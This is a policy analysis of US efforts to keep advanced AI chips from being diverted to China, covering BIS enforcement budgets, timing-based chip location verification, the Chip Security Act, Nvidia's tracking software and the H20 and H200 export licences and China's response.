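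BIS has since posted more people abroad. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, as part of a $303 million budget request for fiscal 2026. Its budget for that year was $235 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler (2026) told Congress that the request would raise the enforcement unit's share from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65.

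Kessler argued that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap. Congress may not appropriate the full request, as happened in fiscal 2026. GAO has also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan to determine how many people it needs.

None of these totals shows how many checks took place in China, so they don't establish whether Beijing was cooperating in 2025 and 2026. They do allow a rough estimate of how many checks would be needed. At 2,000 chips a site, the 879,868 chips licensed for Chinese companies would fill about 440 data centres. Visiting each one once would take nearly a third as many checks as BIS made worldwide each year in 2022 and 2023. Larger sites would mean fewer visits. BIS has moved part of the checking for H200 chips to an American laboratory, but a test before export cannot show where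 the chips are a year later.

### Access as part of the bargain

Supporters of unilateral enforcement can find encouragement in this history. The United States obtained visits to Chinese factories and, as far as the public record shows, gave no inspection rights in return. It offered exports in 2004 and threatened to withhold them in 2022, and China became more cooperative both times. A Chinese refusal also does limited harm to BIS's goal of keeping chips away from certain users, because BIS can stop licensing sales to any buyer it can't check.

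But stopping sales does nothing about the chips already delivered. After a refusal they stay where they are, and BIS knows less about them than before. That would be a serious defect in an agreement where China had promised to limit its use of computing power, because the United States would need to know about those chips.

The threat to withhold exports is also weaker once a Chinese company is on the Entity List, because the Chinese government then loses little by refusing a visit. Washington would have to offer something other than trade, such as a matching right of inspection, which it has not publicly proposed.

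## The Chip Security Act and location checks on exported chips

Inspectors can check a networked chip's location without visiting it, by timing its reply to a server. The reply can reach a server in another country within a few thousandths of a second. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would oblige the Commerce Department to require this kind of check, or an alternative such as an audit, for exported AI chips. The requirement would cover only chips in foreign countries, although timed replies work equally well for chips in the United States.

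### How a timed reply limits distance

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed using signal delay to locate chips and enforce export controls. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Measuring the delay in a chip's reply needs only a network connection, which most data centres already have.

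A landmark server, which is a computer that the verifier trusts at a known location, sends the chip a random number it has never used before and starts a clock. The chip combines this number, called a challenge, with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result, a digital signature. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a device with that chip's key, and the elapsed time limits how far the device can be from the server.

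Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 200 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because computing the signature and routing the messages took up some of that time, and cables seldom run straight. The server can repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest reply, since network congestion only adds delay.

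For the hypothetical data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the limit doesn't have to be tight. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 18 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there could come from either country. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must lie within the limit for each of them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

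An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer is much harder. The chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it, and no signal can travel faster than light. Over fibre, a message needs at least 25 milliseconds to travel from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, and back, whatever software the chip runs.

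This guarantee depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in air, so a verifier can be certain only that a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds is within 300 km. Assuming typical internet delays gives a smaller circle, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast connection could then make a distant chip seem close. They also point out that an attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify its timings. If someone copies a chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

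### What a reply leaves open

A timely reply shows only where a chip is. If the owner of the Malaysian site broke the remote-access rule by renting most of its 2,000 chips to Chinese companies, every chip would still pass the location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related criticism that a chip's location is meaningful only in context.

Suppose instead that 1,940 chips respond and 60 do not. The 60 may be in a repair room, in storage as spares, on a network with no outside connection, or in China. The timing check can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to ask the owner and perhaps visit. Inspectors would at least know which 60 chips to ask for, whereas if they picked serial numbers at random, they might spend most of their time on chips that are where they should be.

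Chips still in crates can't respond to the landmark servers either. As Avellar and Grunewald note, the method gives little visibility between export and installation. If a smuggler diverts a shipment at a port, the servers will show nothing unusual until the chips are due to come online. Even then, anyone will notice that chips are missing only if somebody keeps a list of those expected.

The method has a clear advantage over reading labels because the replicas in the alleged Super Micro scheme could not have signed a challenge. During a visit, an inspector could also ask the owner to switch on a server and have its chips sign a challenge to prove that they hold the right keys.

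### Tests on chips and Nvidia's software

Researchers have built what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary prototype of location checks on Nvidia's H100 chip. It suggests that existing chips can run the checks without new hardware, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on thousands of chips whose owner is trying to deceive the verifier. The chips already have the parts they need to communicate, so Nvidia would mainly have to write an update to the firmware, the basic software inside the chip. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that this would not take much work.

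Nvidia has since built a product on the same principle, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The optional software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The software combines data from the servers with the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

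On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning non-US companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia says customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

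These measures may deter a neocloud from quietly reselling its chips, because it would have to explain the gaps. They will do less about a front company that poses as an ordinary business and never installs the software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse, and that, according to Nvidia, the signed replies work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The researchers' prototype ran on the older H100, so this limit is specific to Nvidia's product, but it excludes many of the chips sold since controls began.

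Nvidia's requirement depends on the company's nationality, so it apparently would not apply to an American neocloud with a site in Malaysia. It certainly would not apply to an owner in Virginia.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the main options by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The researchers judged delay-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. They considered delay-based checks more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate mailed chips as highly as delay-based checks for detecting cheating. Both rankings are based on judgement.

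CSET estimates that delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a round trip. The checks can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same town holds it, or which side of the narrow strait between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor it is on. A licence that ties chips to a named building would therefore still need inspectors.

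CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald cite figures from earlier IAPS work of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The annual cost would equal 1 to 5 per cent of BIS's fiscal 2026 budget, but they expect chipmakers to pay it. The figures do not include the cost of investigating chips that do not respond. If a system covered a million chips and 1 per cent failed to respond in a given month, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips, which would strain BIS's small inspection staff.

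The three researchers conclude that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. They also think the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. They would let companies choose their own method at first, then have BIS either mandate the best one after a testing period or continue to let companies choose.

If each owner has to report on its own chips, the duty may lapse when the chips are resold, and a dishonest owner has no reason to report itself. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and noticing when it is elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the servers, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, because Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it policed its own customers.

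### How many chips smugglers move

The value of location checks depends partly on how many chips smugglers move. CSET says that diversion to China is indisputable but that its exact volume is unknown. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is about half the number Commerce had licensed for sale to Chinese companies by November 2026.

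Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so such totals are rough, but a few known cases give a sense of scale. Prosecutors put the alleged Super Micro scheme at $2.5 billion. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 62,500 chips, or a seventh of the estimated total. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, mapped routes through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen, along with the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. These cases make a total in the hundreds of thousands believable, but they can't show whether it is closer to 200,000 or 800,000.

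Location checks would not block every route by which Chinese companies obtain AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A check in Nvidia's firmware would not help when a buyer has a factory make chips that the buyer designed. A new export requirement also would not recover the chips already in China, and their owners have no reason to install an update that reveals them.

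### The bill from May 2025 to March 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of both parties did the same in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips after sale and preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. He said Nvidia's hardware could already largely do the tracking.

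The bill adopted only the tracking. It would require "chip security mechanisms" on exported chips in the controlled classes and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". Re-export means shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. The mechanism would have to let Commerce reliably verify, as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible at the time, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination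 of concern".

The committee's definition of permitted mechanisms covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Newsroom America lists the main choices as facility inspections, company attestations and delay-based signals. Because only one mechanism is required, a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security could rely on audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents this as an advantage.

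Supporters and critics differ on who would choose the method for checking a chip's location. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose the method that suits them, while Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the choice belongs to Commerce. The Act's text assigns the duty to the Secretary of Commerce, who could presumably leave the choice to companies, as CSET advises for the early years. So the Act might produce a worldwide network of landmark servers or mostly paperwork.

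Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can tidy up beforehand. The committee's text permits surprise audits but doesn't require them. The other complaint is about speed, since the deadlines grew between the two versions:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a first security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
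| Commerce sets up reporting of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and any stronger ones around the end of 2030. Rehman suspects that industry lobbying explains the delay. It may also reflect the time Commerce would need to write rules for a little-used technique.

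The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Under the March text, BIS must be notified if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. A missing confirmation would need an explanation even without evidence of smuggling. The text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Without that record, BIS would struggle to know which chips it should be receiving confirmations for.

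### The defence bill negotiations

Every year for more than half a century, Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy for the coming year. Lawmakers often attach other bills to it because it is so likely to pass. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

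On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill, and only Scott's approval was missing, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. The Act still allowed either location tracking or inventory monitoring to meet its location requirement.

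The two companion bills would make tracking more important. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. If Chinese companies can't buy the best chips legally or easily make their own, they will pay more for smuggled ones.

Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company had recently reinstated (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang acknowledged to the senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, gave a fair summary of the duty and its limit when she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

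### Feasibility, security and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's views in November, saying its representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

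Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks later, the company made its location software compulsory for a class of customers. The association's objection still has some merit if "feasible" means reliable against a determined smuggler, because neither the H100 prototype nor Fleet Intelligence has been shown to be that reliable. The bill does not require that level of reliability, since it limits the duty to what is practicable and an audit is enough to meet it.

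R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that the Chip Security Act would give hackers extra points at which to try to break in, an "attack surface", and that the defence bill leaves too little room to debate this risk. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Foreign buyers may share the worry, and China has already accused Nvidia of hiding tracking functions in its chips.

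Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids such features. But the sentence it quotes means only that the Act cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chipmaker would not be forbidden to install one. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and verify the licence before a chip could connect. Buyers who fear that tracking is a first step towards remote control can cite that plan.

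Supporters have the stronger case that a timed reply reveals little. It gives the server the chip's identity and approximate distance, and Transformer notes that the method does not expose the data on the chip. The central record of all the chips' locations may be a more tempting target, since it would amount to a map of other countries' AI data centres. Centralising responsibility, as CSET recommends, would make the system harder for smugglers to evade but would make a leak more damaging.

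Critics argue that tracking will drive buyers away. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, warns of harm to the AI chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and urges Congress to keep such measures out of the defence bill. CSIS also questions how the Chip Security Act would affect trust in American technology. The direct cost is small compared with chipmakers' profits, and buyers who dislike being tracked have few alternatives in 2026, though they may have more by 2030, when stronger mechanisms are due. Supporters can reply that buyers who prove where their chips are make it easier for Washington to approve further sales.

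### The same check in an American data centre

Location checks in the United States would require little change to the chips themselves. Nvidia sells the same models at home and abroad, and a chip in Virginia can sign a random number just as one in Malaysia can. A chipmaker would probably put the firmware in every unit, because it often doesn't know during manufacturing where a chip will end up. American sites would need landmark servers nearby, a register of where each chip should be, and audits for military and intelligence computers that never connect to outside networks. Google and Amazon, which run many chips of their own design in their own data centres, would have to add equivalent keys and software.

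Even if foreign governments were not a consideration, location checks on chips in the United States could help catch smugglers. A smuggler can buy chips in California, where no export rule requires anyone to register the chips' location, and ship them abroad without telling BIS. If those chips had been reporting their location from California and then stopped, BIS would have a lead to investigate.

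Location checks would be less useful to a foreign government. BIS wants to know whether a particular chip has gone to China. China already knows that American companies keep their chips mostly in the United States, so it would be more interested in how many they have and what they do with them. Timed replies can show that at least a certain number of chips are running near a given place, but like inspections of declared chips, they can't rule out hidden ones. China would also need manufacturing and sales records to set an upper limit on the number of chips, and different methods to learn how they are used.

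China would also have to trust the measurements. It could hardly rely on servers run by Nvidia or a BIS-certified contractor, just as Washington would not rely on servers run by Huawei. In principle, China could use its own servers. One in its Washington embassy could time replies from the data centres of northern Virginia, roughly 50 km away. The round trip would take about half a millisecond, plus computing time. But China would need the public record that matches each chip to its key, and it would have to believe that Nvidia had not made copies of the keys for the American government.

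The legal changes would be larger. The committee's text does not cover a sale from California to a data centre in Virginia, because that is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Deleting the words "foreign country" would still leave export as the trigger, so Congress would have to attach the duty to something that also happens at home, such as selling, installing or running a chip. Foster's planned operating licence would do this if it applied to American sites. The results would still go to American officials, and the United States would need a separate agreement, and probably new legislation, to give another government a right to them.

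## H20 and H200 sales to China and Beijing's response

Most of the new American checks concern companies in third countries, such as Malaysia, that might pass chips on to China. Since 2025, however, the United States has also let Nvidia sell some AI chips directly to Chinese companies, first the H20 and then the much faster H200. Beijing has more ways to respond than Malaysia's government does, and by late 2026 it had questioned Nvidia, held up the imports and steered Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

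### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after earlier controls had barred its better chips. The H20's TPP of about 2,400 is half the 4,800 threshold for the strictest class, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, reports that Nvidia's chips then left the Chinese market for a time and describes the requirement as a bargaining chip in the US-China tariff dispute. In mid-July the administration changed its mind and said it would grant licences.

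In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Washington could infer from the payments how much Chinese companies were spending, but not where the chips were or who was using them. The payments also gave the government, which polices the sales, a financial interest in approving them.

### The summons of July 2025

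On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning ways into a device that its owner does not know about. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said it was protecting Chinese users and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

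The CAC cited American sources as its evidence. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked the lawmakers' demand to Senator Cotton's bill, the Senate version of the Chip Security Act.

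None of this shows that an H20 could track its owner or shut down on command. Congress had not passed the bill, which concerned future exports anyway, and the technology could be mature without being in the H20. The CAC did not describe any test of an H20 or any case in which someone had located or disabled one.

The question was still reasonable. Congressman Bill Foster had already said much the same about tracking, and researchers later ran location checks on the H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. Owners who accept firmware updates from Nvidia also have to trust whatever the next update contains.

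Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). This denial addresses the accusation about remote shutdown, but it addresses location less directly, since a chip can reveal roughly where it is without giving anyone control over it. Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence software reports a chip's approximate location with the customer's knowledge.

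The CAC also told Nvidia to submit proof, which is difficult to provide. Nvidia could show Chinese engineers its source code, but the engineers would still have to confirm that the chips in China run that code and nothing else. Tests can reveal a hidden function if it activates, but they can't rule out one that activates only on a secret command. Washington would have the same problem with Chinese hardware, so any mutual regime that relies on features inside chips would need equipment that both sides trust.

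Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The security accusations in the July statement were only about the H20, so security may not have been the only reason for discouraging purchases.

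### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He added that Xi had responded positively (Pearl 2026, *Nvidia Stops Shipping H200s to Customers in China*). The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to approve it. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. BIS can still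 refuse an exporter that meets every condition.

The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China, later transfers between Chinese companies, and sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, so each chip has to pass through the United States on its way to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), this lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrive. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose an import tariff.

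The exporter has to certify that it meets the conditions and supply evidence for many of them. BIS could check some of this evidence without leaving the United States, but for the rest it would need records or access in China:

| Condition | What BIS receives | Does checking it need access inside China? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is within the performance limits | A US laboratory's certificate for each shipment | No |
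| Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users | The exporter's supply data | No |
| Exports to China stay within half of US shipments | The exporter's sales data | No |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | The exporter's confirmation | Yes, for actual use |
| The buyer screens its customers | A description of the buyer's procedures | Yes, to see whether it follows them |
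| The exporter discloses remote users | A list from the buyer | Partly: BIS can research the names but not confirm that the list is complete |
| Cloud companies and their users restrict access to models trained on the chips | The exporter's verification, through the buyer if necessary | Yes, in most cases |
| The site is physically secure | A description of the security | Yes |

### Conditions BIS can check at home

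The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may not belong to a company from China or another D:5 country. For each shipment, it chooses a representative sample and confirms that the chips' computing speed, memory and connections do not exceed the specifications in the licence application. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time, and the exporter using it then loses case-by-case review until it finds another approved laboratory.

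This testing would catch an exporter that shipped a more powerful chip under an H200 label. It is probably the easiest condition to enforce, because the chips are in the United States and the exporter wants them released. But the rule does not require the laboratory to add anything that would make the chips easier to find later.

The volume limit also depends on American records. For each model, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to those customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China, and more as its American sales grew.

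BIS wrote that conditions like this volume limit should keep China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. The limit can't do that alone, because it doesn't cover smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or China's own production. To apply the limit, BIS has to know how many H200s American commercial customers have received, which gives the US government a partial count of the chips in the United States. The Chinese government would presumably like to have that count, but the rule doesn't entitle China to see it.

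### Conditions that depend on Chinese records

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Military users and blacklisted companies may not use the chips remotely either. The exporter can't know this first-hand, so it relies on the buyer to describe how the buyer screens customers. The buyer also lists the remote users it intends to serve that are located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

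Suppose a Chinese cloud company applies for 10,000 H200s and lists 300 customers. BIS can search for those names in company registers and intelligence files, and it may find that one is a front for a military institute. It can't tell from Washington whether the company left out a customer, or whether a listed customer lets somebody else use its account. A cloud company's customers may also change every week, but the rule refers to intended users at the time of the application and does not require regular updates. BIS could require them in an individual licence.

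Chinese law may complicate these disclosures. The Data Security Law, one of the laws the CAC had cited against Nvidia, requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign law-enforcement agencies data stored in China. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to a customer list that reaches BIS through Nvidia, but a cautious company would want its government's permission first.

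The most demanding condition concerns the models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud users will transfer the weights of a model trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Read literally, the condition would stop a start-up that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing the weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do. BIS could see from Washington that a company had published a model, but it would need training logs from the start-up or the cloud company to show which chips had produced it.

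The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate". The rule does not mention inspections in China or location tracking, but the phrase could cover a visit if the Chinese commerce ministry agreed to one.

BIS may not have examined the paperwork very closely. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Rushing the application review would do little to weaken the laboratory test, which takes place later. It would do more to weaken scrutiny of the user lists and screening procedures, because the review is the main opportunity to spot problems with them.

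### From licences to deliveries

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then the delay was largely on the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) described a Chinese system that mirrored the American one. An H200 now needed an export licence from Washington and an import licence from Beijing, which decided each case separately. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*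 (Tom's Hardware), many were to remain in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), and several other internet companies had similar numbers by November. Even if all ten approved companies had received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, or about 11 per cent of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce had licensed. That would still be a useful amount of computing power, since one company's 10,000 H200s have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times what a data centre in Malaysia may supply to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

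A far larger number of H200s had reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put the stock there at about 600,000. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS these chips have already reached their destination country, while Beijing regards them as imports it has yet to approve. Officials would have to count the chips by hand while they are in storage.

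That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low a price, that would be 120,000 H200s, a fifth of the reported stock. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in a different quarter, or the sources may have overestimated the stock. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments has a reliable count of the licensed chips, even though they should be much easier to count than smuggled ones.

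Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast alone is weak evidence that sales will stay at zero, because in August Nvidia had also expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*) and then made the $2.4 billion of sales.

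Nvidia could afford to stop selling to China, since those sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, though the company later reinstated him. Caixin judged that the new management was more cautious about China. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that national security was changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The sales apparently remained legal, since none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule alters the H200 policy.

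The sales give some support to those who favour unilateral checks. Large Chinese companies wanted the H200 enough to accept American screening, user lists and limits on what they could do with their models, and the United States offered no inspection rights in exchange. But Beijing wanted the H200 much less than the companies did, and it could make their concessions almost useless by keeping the chips out of China.

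### What China objects to

Beijing may object to any tracking of AI chips on its territory, or only to tracking that a foreign government controls. If it objects to all tracking, a mutual regime could not include location checks. If it objects only to foreign control, it might accept location checks with changes to who runs them and who receives the results.

The CAC's statement gives some support to the broader objection because it mentioned tracking alongside remote shutdown, although a foreign power that can shut chips down is far more dangerous than one that only knows where they are. The CAC did not describe any form of tracking it would accept. China might also consider the locations of its AI data centres a military secret and resist compiling a central record of them, even for its own use, in case the record leaked.

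More of the evidence suggests that Beijing objects to foreign control. The CAC complained about functions that American lawmakers wanted for American purposes. China has long accepted visits by US officials, though in 2007 it objected to those that bypassed its commerce ministry. As an exporter, it demands information about foreign buyers itself. In 2026 it let in H200s under a rule that required their buyers to disclose remote users to BIS. These are imperfect precedents for location checks, which could continue for years, because a buyer writes its own list of remote users and a visit ends after a day.

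The H200 sales cast doubt on whether tracking was Beijing's main concern, because China kept most of the chips out even though the January rule did not require tracking. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise offers the simpler explanation that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. This fits the small import quotas, which gave the biggest companies some help without letting them build everything on American hardware. Caixin also treats the licences and the halt as matters of trade and company policy, and does not mention tracking.

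Security and industrial policy are hard to separate, however. A government that fears a foreign off switch has good reason to build its own chip industry, and may also publicise that fear to protect the industry. The H200 is also an imperfect test, because Chinese officials could have suspected hidden functions whatever the January rule required, and they knew while deciding on imports that Congress was considering a tracking mandate.

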